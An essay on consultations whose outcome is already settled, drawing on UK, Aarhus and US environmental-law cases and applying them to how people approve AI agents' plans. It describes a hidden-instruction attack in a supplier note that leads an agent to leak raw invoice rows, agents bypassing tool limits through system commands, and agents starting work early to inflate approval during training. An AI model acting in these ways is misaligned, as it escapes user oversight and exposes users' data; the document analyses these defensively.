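The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) is the best-known case about a consultation that presented its outcome as settled. In 2013 the British government stopped funding a national benefit that paid some or all of poorer households' council tax, a local property tax. Each English council had to design its own replacement with about 10% less money and consult residents on a draft.

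Haringey council, in north London, wrote to the 36,000 households that qualified for the old benefit. It told them that it would receive much less money and that "this means" the new scheme would reduce support for people below pension age. In a questionnaire, it asked whether the cut should fall equally on everyone of working age or spare some groups. It didn't mention that it could instead raise council tax, cut services or draw on its £76.8 million of reserves. About 58% of English councils covered some or all of their shortfall in ways like these.

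The Supreme Court rejected the lower courts' view that residents would have known about the alternatives anyway. Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, found that Haringey had represented the cut "as being an accomplished fact" and left open only how to share it out. Residents who knew of other options would therefore have concluded that those options were irrelevant. They also had no obvious way to know why Haringey had rejected the options, even if the options themselves were obvious.

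The replies are consistent with this. Haringey received 1,251 questionnaires and 36 letters and emails. The judgment mentions at least ten suggestions to cut services and at least 11 to raise council tax, together less than 2% of the replies. No other group of residents received a letter listing the alternatives, so nobody can tell how many more would have proposed them. The consultation did help persuade Haringey to exempt disabled people from the cut, but residents had hardly any influence over whether the council chose an alternative to it.

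Haringey could prefer the cut as long as it outlined the realistic alternatives and said why it had rejected them. The court praised Birmingham's council, which also wanted to reduce support but told residents that it could keep the old level if it raised council tax by about 4.4%, cut services, or did some of each. Birmingham asked people who wanted the council to contribute more which of these they would choose. A firm could use similar wording for its database: "We could keep the old system, but we would have to pay for repairs and accept slower searches. We prefer to move because..."

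Lord Wilson based the rule mainly on fairness to people who stood to lose money, while Lord Reed based it on the purpose of this statute, which was to let the public take part in the decision. On Lord Reed's approach, other consultations may not need to mention rejected options. Local Government Lawyer's *There is no alternative* notes that shortly before the *Moseley* judgment, the Court of Appeal had held that leaving out rejected options is unfair only in exceptional cases.

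The court declared the consultation unlawful, but the cut stayed in force. The court refused to order a new consultation because the scheme had by then been running for more than a year and Haringey had no plans to change it.

### When all options are open

The Aarhus Convention is a treaty that gives people rights to environmental information and a say in environmental decisions. For projects such as power stations and landfills, Article 6(4) requires governments to let the public participate early, "when all options are open". A committee of legal experts hears complaints that a country has broken the treaty.

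One complaint concerned the Borssele nuclear power plant in the Netherlands, which opened in 1973 with a design life of 40 years. In 2006 the Dutch government promised the operator in a contract that it would not seek to close the plant before the end of 2033, and that it would pay compensation if it did. Parliament wrote the 2033 date into law in 2010. In 2012 the government gave the public six weeks to comment on extending the plant's design life to that date, and in 2013 it approved the extension.

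The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee concluded in its *Findings and recommendations with regard to communication ACCC/C/2014/104* (2019) that the Netherlands had broken Article 6(4). The government argued that it could still have refused the extension if the plant had proved unsafe. The committee replied that being able to refuse on one ground doesn't leave all options open. It also quoted the minister's answer to the public that "the date of shutdown has already been decided". Because nobody had consulted the general public before the 2006 contract or the 2010 law, the 2012 consultation came too late to remedy the breach.

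Haringey and the Netherlands made opposite mistakes. Haringey told residents that the cut was unavoidable, although its councillors had not yet voted and could have chosen differently. The Dutch government invited comments on the extension as if it were undecided, when it had already promised the operator the date.

In a British case collected by the European Environmental Bureau (2026), a network of environmental groups, the committee said that authorities may choose and promote a preferred option. But the public must be able to challenge it and propose alternatives, and the authority must give reasons for rejecting those alternatives. In a French case, the committee said that a legal power to refuse applications isn't enough if authorities hardly ever refuse comparable ones.

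Authorities must also present the options as open. Lithuania titled a decree "overhead power line" and described only above-ground cables in its notices and brochures. The committee found that this gave people the impression that the government had already ruled out burying the line, even though it could still legally have done so.

The committee has less power than a court. It recommended that the Netherlands change its laws and practices so that the public can participate when the government next decides how long a nuclear activity may continue, but it did not change the plant's licence. Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* reports that before the treaty's members met in November 2025, the UK said it would refuse to endorse the committee's findings against it.

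### Promising first and studying later

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The study must cover any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources", a phrase from the law's history quoted in *NEPA Without CEQ*. Courts use similar words to test for predetermination, which means deciding too soon. In *Forest Guardians v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2010), a federal appeals court held that predetermination occurs only when an agency, before completing the study, irreversibly commits itself to a plan that depends on the study reaching a particular result. An agency may therefore strongly and openly favor a project as long as it can still back out.

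An agency failed this kind of test in a case about whaling by the Makah Tribe in Washington State. According to Quimbee's *Metcalf v. Daley*, federal officials agreed in writing in 1996 to ask the International Whaling Commission for a whale quota for the tribe. They drafted an environmental assessment in August 1997, signed a new agreement with the tribe on 13 October, and four days later issued a final assessment with a finding of no significant impact. The appeals court ruled that the assessment was too late and inadequate, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000).

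ICT News' *Court of Appeals suspends Makah whaling* reports that the judges thought the earlier agreement might have biased the assessment, and whaling had to stop. The government assessed the plan again but lost again in *Anderson v. Evans* (Animal Legal & Historical Center) because it still hadn't prepared a full environmental impact statement. A court can cancel an approval and demand a proper study, but it can't remove officials' original preference, and it doesn't forbid them to reach the same decision afterwards. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's view that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" action.

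Challengers have had a harder time since 2025. That year, the White House council that wrote the government-wide NEPA rules withdrew them, including a rule against committing resources in ways that would bias an agency's choice. Agencies now rely on their own procedures. The campaign group Earthjustice complained that 16 agencies had announced major changes at once and given the public only 30 days to comment.

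In May 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges must give agencies "substantial" deference over these studies. It also held that agencies needn't analyse the effects of separate projects (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). The case was about what a study must cover, not when an agency may commit itself, so the rule against predetermination survives. But the remedy may be weaker. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, a court that sends a flawed study back doesn't always have to suspend the approval, so a project could go ahead while the agency corrects the study.

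Courts still sometimes require agencies to complete reviews before making a decision. In December 2025, a federal court in Montana cancelled approvals for a forestry project near Yellowstone because the agency had not done the specific analyses the law required. According to the National Law Review's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* (2026), the ruling means that agencies can't put off required reviews until after they approve a project.

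### Whether consulting early changes the outcome

An authority could follow all these rules and still do what it always intended. The best evidence on this is *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 108 American environmental impact statements from a 22-year period. It found that public comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. Agencies changed the set of alternatives in 78 of the 108 and credited the public in 69 of those. In 45 cases, they credited the public for changes to their plans for limiting environmental damage.

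However, agencies rarely dropped their preferred option. According to the study's summary, comments led to an entirely new preferred option in 11% of cases, yet agencies chose a new one in 21 of 104 cases (20%) and credited the public every time. These figures conflict unless they count different things. On either figure, comments are much more likely to lead agencies to modify a project than to replace it.

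These results also depend on agencies' own explanations. An agency that had other reasons to change a project might still credit the public, since this makes it look responsive. The study also doesn't compare early and late consultation, so it shows that comments can matter but not that timing does. A better test would randomly assign similar projects to public comment either before or after the agency names its preferred option, then compare how often the agency changes its plans.

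Shapiro found in *When Will They Listen* that agencies writing federal regulations made changes more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer language, but significantly less often when it asked for substantive changes. Similarly, the Dutch government admitted that the public's comments in the Borssele case had clarified its reasoning without changing the decision or the licence conditions.

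Lord Wilson gave two practical reasons for consulting fairly: it leads to better decisions, and it spares people a sense of injustice. Consulting people after the decision can partly reduce their sense of injustice without improving the decision. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students felt more fairly treated when they could speak, even if the decision had already been made.

### Signs that someone has already decided

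The cases suggest several signs that a reviewer, or an auditor acting for reviewers, could look for in an AI plan.

| Sign | Example from public law | What to look for in the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Backing out would cost money | The Dutch government owed compensation if it closed the plant early | A supplier contract with a cancellation fee |
| Someone else has a promise | US officials agreed to seek a whaling quota before assessing it | A launch date that the firm has given to customers |
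| Alternatives are missing | Haringey left out council tax, services and reserves | No mention of repairing the old database |
| The wording assumes one result | Lithuania's "overhead power line" | "The move" instead of "a proposal to move" |
| Work has begun | Kazakhstan held a hearing after construction had started | Records that the agent has already copied or deleted |
| The dates are in the wrong order | An authority records its decision before the consultation closes | A final sign-off before the deadline for comments |
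| Nobody ever refuses | French authorities' power to refuse had to be real in practice | An approver who has never rejected a similar plan |

The Kazakh case comes from the European Environmental Bureau's collection, and the warning about dates from the Consultation Institute.

A single sign that a decision was made before the consultation is seldom enough to prove it. When a Dutch municipality agreed "in principle" to cooperate with a wind-farm developer, the Aarhus committee didn't accept that the province could no longer reject the site. Similarly, an approver who has never refused a plan may have seen only good ones. A firm that has copied records can still delete the copies, so it is much less committed to a plan than a firm that has deleted records it can't recover.

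The signs also reveal different problems. Missing alternatives and one-sided wording can distort what reviewers say. A cancellation fee that the firm keeps secret can't influence their answers, but it makes the firm less likely to act on a refusal. An auditor therefore needs to read both the message sent to reviewers and the contracts they never saw. The contracts are better evidence of whether the firm could still change its decision, since anyone can replace "the plan" with "a proposal" without reopening it.

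## How to ask so that a refusal is a real option

To get answers it can rely on, the firm has to change when it asks about the database move, what else it offers and what happens when someone says no, as well as how it words the message. No study seems to have tested these changes on AI plans that varied in how settled they looked, so most of the support comes from research on AI advice, surveys and permission prompts.

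| Procedure | Extra approval it should remove | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before showing or starting the plan | From people who adapt to the plan or follow the first suggestion | Interrupts work, and some people have no view yet | Fairly good for AI advice |
| Offer a worked-out alternative, including doing nothing | From people who assume there is no other option | Work on a plan the firm may drop | Court cases, but no experiments |
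| Make refusals binding and show past ones | From people who think objecting is futile | Stops some good plans | Surveys and one large observational study |
| Separate "not this step" from "not this approach" | From people who expect the agent to find another route | An extra question for those who refuse | Interviews and incident reports |
| Record objections apart from the verdict | None, but it reveals doubts among approvers | Time to read them | Untested |
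| Take anonymous answers | From people who fear the consequences of objecting | Harder to follow up | Indirect |
| Show what the action would do | From people who misjudge a plan or assume someone has checked it | Slower, more tiring decisions | One small experiment |

### Asking first

Staff can't adapt to a plan they haven't seen. The firm could ask them, before it circulates the details, whether they would replace the old database at all and what a move would have to preserve. A user could likewise tell an agent what result she wants before it starts work.

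Two experiments show that early information carries extra weight. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary influenced people's attitudes and intentions to buy more when they read it before other users' reviews rather than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people's estimates shifted further towards a number when they saw it before the background facts rather than after. The paper reports this difference as 0.52 standard deviations, although its published averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8. Neither experiment varied whether an outcome was settled.

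The firm also has to keep the first answer, because people revise it later. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, and they still moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates on average. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. Moving towards good advice can be sensible, but anyone who saw only the final estimates couldn't tell how much of each came from the pathologist. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) recorded workers' choices before showing them an AI recommendation, to distinguish those who adopted the recommendation from those who already agreed with it.

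Suppose 45 of 100 staff want a new database before reading the plan, and 58 approve the plan afterwards. The firm can ask those who changed their minds why. Some may have learned how slow the old system is, which is a good reason to switch. Others may mention only the date in the plan, which suggests they may have approved because the switch seemed already decided.

Asking first takes time and interrupts people. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists. In one, they had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's. The paper suggests that AI may help most when it disrupts people's work least. A user can't sensibly make a provisional decision about every command an agent runs, so asking first suits whole plans better. Some people will also invent an opinion when the firm asks. An early answer from someone who hasn't thought about databases deserves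 less weight than a later one from someone who has.

### A real alternative

A reviewer who sees only one plan may approve it because she can't think of anything else. The firm can describe at least one alternative in as much detail as the plan it prefers, with a cost, a date and the main risks. One alternative should be to do nothing, which also has consequences. If the plan is to replace a database, for example, the option of keeping the old one needs figures for repairs and slow searches.

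Birmingham's council did this, unlike Haringey's, but the court cases don't show how many people would have answered differently. No experiment seems to have tested whether offering a do-nothing option reduces approval of a plan that looks settled.

An AI agent can draft an alternative in minutes, so most of the work falls on the people who have to read it. A firm could also offer a weak alternative to make its own plan look good. It could guard against this by having someone who prefers the alternative describe it.

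The firm could ask people to choose between the move and doing nothing, and ask separately which other plan they would prefer. This would avoid the tactical voting that a three-way choice encourages. If people reject the move, the firm can use their second answer to decide what to propose next.

### A refusal that takes effect

People who think objecting is futile need their refusal to have an effect, and they need to know that it will. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) write in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that when votes are meant to guide institutions and AI systems, participants "must understand, and it must be true", that voting for something makes it more likely.

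The firm could announce before the vote that it will cancel the move if more than half of its staff refuse. Or it could promise that if anyone who refuses names a risk to customer records, it will suspend the move until an engineer from outside the project has answered the objection. Either rule can increase the amount by which an objection lowers the chance of the move, which is p in the condition p × L > c.

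If the firm can't let staff decide every plan, it could let them decide a randomly chosen share. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004) tested random selection at a sports memorabilia show in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*. Groups voted on whether every member should buy a ticket stub from a famous baseball game at a fixed price, and the researchers varied the probability that the vote would be binding. The results fitted the knife-edge rule, under which any chance above zero is enough to give people a reason to vote truthfully. A firm could truthfully tell staff that one in five of their votes, chosen by lot, will be final.

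Some evidence suggests that a reviewer's chance of deciding the outcome should not be very small. When Chen and Schonger made people's gifts to charity less likely to take effect, people became 50% more generous in the laboratory and 33% more online. Reviewers with a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding might similarly give the answer that seems most principled instead of the one they would choose if they had to live with it.

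Evidence that earlier refusals worked may encourage people to speak up. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, analysed 399,364 reports to FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards complaints about potholes, graffiti and broken streetlights to local councils. People whose first report was successful were 57% more likely to send a second. They advise organizations to show people the effect of their participation. But the study was observational, and councils that fix potholes quickly may differ in other ways that encourage reports. Reporting a pothole is also easier than opposing an employer's plan.

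For the database, the firm could write: "Staff refused 14 plans last year. We cancelled 9, changed 4 and went ahead with 1, for the reason given here." The list should include the refusal that failed, because listing only the successes would lead people to overestimate their influence.

A refusal given to an AI agent also has to cover the effect of a command, not just the command. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, system commands bypassed the limits on an agent's built-in tools. An agent that couldn't read a file with its usual tool could often read it with another command. The software that runs the agent therefore has to block access to the file itself.

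When refusals are binding, people will sometimes stop plans that would have helped them. This is a reason to choose the voting rule carefully, for instance by requiring a majority, but it does not justify holding a vote and then ignoring the result.

### Refusing a step or refusing the approach

A single "deny" button doesn't tell an agent whether the user objects to one command or to the whole approach. The agent could instead offer three kinds of refusal:

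- "Skip this step and continue."
- "Stop this approach and propose another."
- "Stop the task."

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, an automated system that has part of this design. When a command is blocked, Caper undoes its effects, gives the agent the reason, and tells it to choose a safer alternative instead of trying the same operation in another form. But a language model makes these decisions, and a block rejects only one action, not the task. A person also needs a way to reject the whole approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests letting users add instructions such as "Prefer approach Y over Z", which would carry over to later steps.

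Only people who refuse have to answer the extra question, which makes objecting more work and could push a busy user towards "approve". A plain "no" should therefore be enough to pause the work. If the user gives no further answer and the next steps would be hard to undo, the agent should assume that she objects to the approach. This will cause some needless delays. The evidence for separating the two kinds of refusal comes from interviews and incident reports, since no experiment seems to have compared such buttons.

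### Objections and names

The firm should ask everyone, including those who approve, "What is the most likely problem with this move?" If only opponents have to explain themselves, writing a comment marks a person as an opponent. Asking everyone won't remove any extra approval, but the firm will learn how many of its 58 approvers expect to lose records.

Whoever decides which comments contain a serious objection shouldn't know what each reviewer read about the plan's status, since this could affect how they judge a vague comment.

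Anonymity removes a different obstacle, the fear of what a manager will do. But the firm can't ask an anonymous employee what she meant, and anonymity may not work in a team of four, where people recognize each other's complaints. An outside organization could collect the answers, ask follow-up questions and pass on the objections without names. Chen and Schonger went further in a laboratory experiment, where people sealed anonymous decisions in envelopes and a public random draw determined which ones the researchers shredded unopened. They didn't compare anonymous decisions with named ones, though, so their results don't show how much difference anonymity makes.

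### Prompts that show consequences

Even a reviewer with full power to refuse can approve something harmful because the request looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks normal.

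The paper proposes a prompt that repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows exactly what the agent is about to send. The prompt then gives the combined effect in one statement, that the file was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It links to the events behind that statement so the user can check it. The prompt doesn't call the request a violation, which leaves the judgment to the user.

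Each of the four interfaces had 20 volunteers, who judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
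| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the new prompt. A single statement may be too short to explain such a case.

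An approval under the new prompt was still stronger evidence that the request was safe. If safe and unsafe requests are equally likely, a request approved under the new prompt is 78% likely to be safe, compared with 63% when the approver saw only the short description.

The new prompt took about twice as long as the short description, and people found it more demanding. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert, but a user who sees one dangerous request a month may stop reading. People might also trust a wrong summary instead of checking the facts.

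A prompt can state a command's consequences only if the software can determine them. Wu and colleagues give the example of a routine command to clean up and rebuild a program, which deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it does, and gives a model a short report. On a test with harm hidden inside ordinary tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. A model made the decisions in these tests, but people could read such reports too.

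Running the command on a copy first makes refusing easy, because the system can discard the copy, but it also shows the reviewer finished work, which may make the outcome look settled. The prompt should include a sentence explaining that the agent has changed only a copy and will discard it if she refuses. No experiment seems to have measured whether such a sentence is enough to correct that impression.

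### Testing for approval inflation

To find out how much a plan's status affects approval, a firm can run an experiment:

1. Write one description of the plan, including its costs, the alternatives, who has checked it and what nobody has checked.
2. Make decided, open and no-status versions that are otherwise identical.
3. Assign each reviewer to one version at random.
4. Ask everyone to approve or refuse, and then to list any problems.
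5. Ask what they believed about the plan and whether they thought their answer could affect it.
6. Compare the approval rates, and compare the share of reviewers who raised a serious objection.

Random assignment shows whether the wording had an effect, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, but not why. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, show how one label can change people's beliefs about other facts. They asked 3,080 Americans about a fictional country developing nuclear weapons, and described it as either a democracy or not a democracy. People who read "democracy" were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Asking participants to think about the situation in general terms didn't help. Adding details mostly corrected beliefs about those details and closely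 related ones.

The word "scheduled" may likewise suggest that an engineer has tested the backups. Stating in all three versions whether anyone has tested them should remove most of that effect. Reviewers might still infer other things, such as that the chief executive likes the plan, so the firm should ask them about background facts that the plan's status can't have changed. One example is whether anyone had tested the backups before the firm chose a date. If the decided group is more likely to answer yes to such questions, some of its inflated approval probably comes from what people inferred.

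Dafoe and colleagues had more success with scenarios in which chance determined the fact they were studying. The firm could likewise tell everyone that it has several equally ready plans and will draw lots to choose which become final. People could then infer nothing about a plan's quality from its status. The firm should also state the odds. In an experiment about a company that gave out childcare places by lottery, winning or losing still changed people's beliefs about the company. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that winners may have assumed there were more places because they hadn't been told the odds.

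### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose 50% of reviewers would approve with no status given and 60% would approve if the plan were decided. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If a₁ and a₂ are the two approval rates, the number of reviewers needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₂ − a₁)²

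The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here n is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the firm needs about 390 reviewers per group and 1,170 in all.

The number of reviewers needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would take fewer than 100 reviewers per group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,570. With 100 people per group, the database firm could detect its 18-point inflation, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 32 points, so the firm wouldn't know whether the announcement's effect was small or large.

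These numbers apply only if the firm chooses one main comparison in advance. To test all three pairs of groups without raising its overall risk of a false alarm, it needs about 520 reviewers per group. Few firms have that many staff to ask, though a company that collects thousands of ratings to train a model could easily run the test. A smaller firm could combine results from several plans to get an average, but it wouldn't have a reliable figure for any one plan.

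### Why the test needs three groups

A simpler test would compare only the decided and open versions. The following invented results show what it would miss.

| Approval if decided | Approval with no status | Approval if open | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 40% | 40% | The announcement raised approval |
| 58% | 58% | 40% | People already assumed the firm had decided, or the word "open" encouraged resistance |
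| 58% | 49% | 40% | Both versions changed people's answers |

The decided and open groups differ by 18 points in every row, but approval inflation is 18 points, zero and 9 points. The firm needs the no-status group to see this variation. Without the open group, the firm would see 58% in both remaining groups in the second row and might conclude that status made no difference, when most reviewers who weren't told the status had guessed that the decision was final.

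The open group isn't a neutral baseline either, because Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons found that people resisted a restriction when they might still escape it. To help explain the second row, the firm could ask people in the no-status group whether they thought it had already decided. If few did, resistance in the open group becomes the better explanation.

### Why one correction won't fit every plan

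The firm found 18 points of inflation for the database, but subtracting 18 points from every approval rate would be a mistake because inflation varies between plans. If staff resist a plan because the firm has imposed it, inflation is negative, and the subtraction would make the result less accurate. If 95% of people would approve a plan anyway, inflation can't exceed 5 points. Inflation should also depend on how much people care, how credible the announcement is and whether earlier refusals worked.

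Mohr and colleagues noted that theory doesn't predict which way people who feel powerless will lean. Even testing whether approval inflation differs by 10 points between two plans would take about twice as many reviewers per group as detecting 10 points of inflation in one plan.

A fixed correction would be especially risky in training. Suppose a developer subtracts 20 points from the approval of any plan an agent has already begun. If starting early raises approval of one kind of plan by 35 points, the agent still gains 15 points it didn't earn. Training would then favour the plans for which the correction is too small. Collecting approval before the agent starts avoids this problem.

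### Labels have to be true

The firm can run the test in two ways without lying. One plan can't be both decided and open, so describing it both ways would be a lie, which would be wrong and would also teach staff not to believe the next announcement.

One approach is to use plans whose status really differs. If the firm is moving 20 departments to the new database, it could draw lots to make the schedule final in some and leave it open in others. It would then have to ignore refusals in the departments where the schedule is final, which is acceptable only when the stakes are low and the firm could rightfully have decided without a vote anyway. Staff might talk to colleagues in other departments, so the firm should collect the answers quickly. Because people in one department share a manager and a workload, it would also need more reviewers than the formula gives.

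The other way is to use hypothetical plans and say that they are hypothetical. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling people what the researchers were trying to show didn't change the effects. This offers some reassurance that openness needn't spoil the results.

However, people don't have to live with a hypothetical database, so they have no reason to make peace with it and nothing to lose by objecting. The test could therefore miss rationalization and presumed futility even if both affect real plans. It would be better at showing what people infer from the wording. If a firm finds no inflation in a hypothetical test, its real approvals could still be inflated.

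### When nobody can undo the decision

Refusal can't be a real option once an agent has deleted the only copy of a file or published a password. Caper, for example, can restore files within its own workspace but can't recall data that has left it, so it cuts off outside network access while it tests a command, and reports any attempt to connect.

The best protection is to divide the plan so that the irreversible part comes last. The firm could copy its records to the new database, run both systems for a month, and hold a binding vote before deleting the old one. Staff would then know how well the new system works while they could still keep the old one. Running two systems costs money. People may also have started to adapt to the new system by the time they vote, so the firm could compare their votes with the answers it collected at the start.

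Sometimes the firm has to act before it can ask anyone, for instance to stop an attack on its systems. When it asks afterwards, it should say what the answer can and can't change: "We have deleted the old records and can't restore them. Your answer won't change that, but we will use it to decide how to handle the supplier records in June."

The firm can use the answers as evidence for next time, but they don't authorize what it has already done. The evidence is imperfect because people may have come to accept the loss. The firm will probably learn more by asking about the supplier records, which still exist, than by asking whether it was right to delete the others.

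### Exaggeration and fatigue

People who can refuse a proposal also have a reason to bargain. Carson and colleagues describe a vote on school funding in which officials will return with a new proposal if the current one fails. A voter may reject an amount she prefers to the present budget because she hopes for a better offer.

The same could happen with the database. Suppose an employee values the current plan at 10 points, a version with more training at 30 and no move at 0. If she thinks a refusal has a 50% chance of producing the version with more training and will otherwise end the project, refusing is worth 15 points to her, so she refuses the current plan even though she prefers it to no move.

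The firm could discourage people from rejecting a plan just to get a better one by promising not to propose another version for a year, but it might then lose a plan that needed only a small change. It could instead let people answer "yes, but I would prefer more training". Or it could give each person a few vetoes a year, so that using one to bargain leaves fewer for plans they truly oppose. With AI agents, bargaining is often harmless, because a user who rejects a plan to get a better one is using the button as its designers intended, as long as nobody takes her refusal to mean she wants no plan at all.

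Asking more questions also tires people, and they approve more readily when tired. A firm can ask a random fifth of its staff about each plan and save the full experiment for a few important ones. The checkpoints that Zhou and colleagues tested let a user review several of an agent's steps at once. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents read logs without asking but always ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible, but warns that very fine categories become a burden to maintain.

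Some ways of reducing the number of questions would bring back the original problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that before a medium-risk action, an agent could notify the user and give her perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. This may be convenient, but a user who was away from her screen has not approved anything, so the developer shouldn't record her silence as a preference. The guide also suggests that an agent could learn to stop asking about actions a user always approves. If she approved them because the work was already under way, the agent would turn that inflated approval into standing permission. It would be safer for the agent to stop asking only when a rule she chose before the work began allows it.
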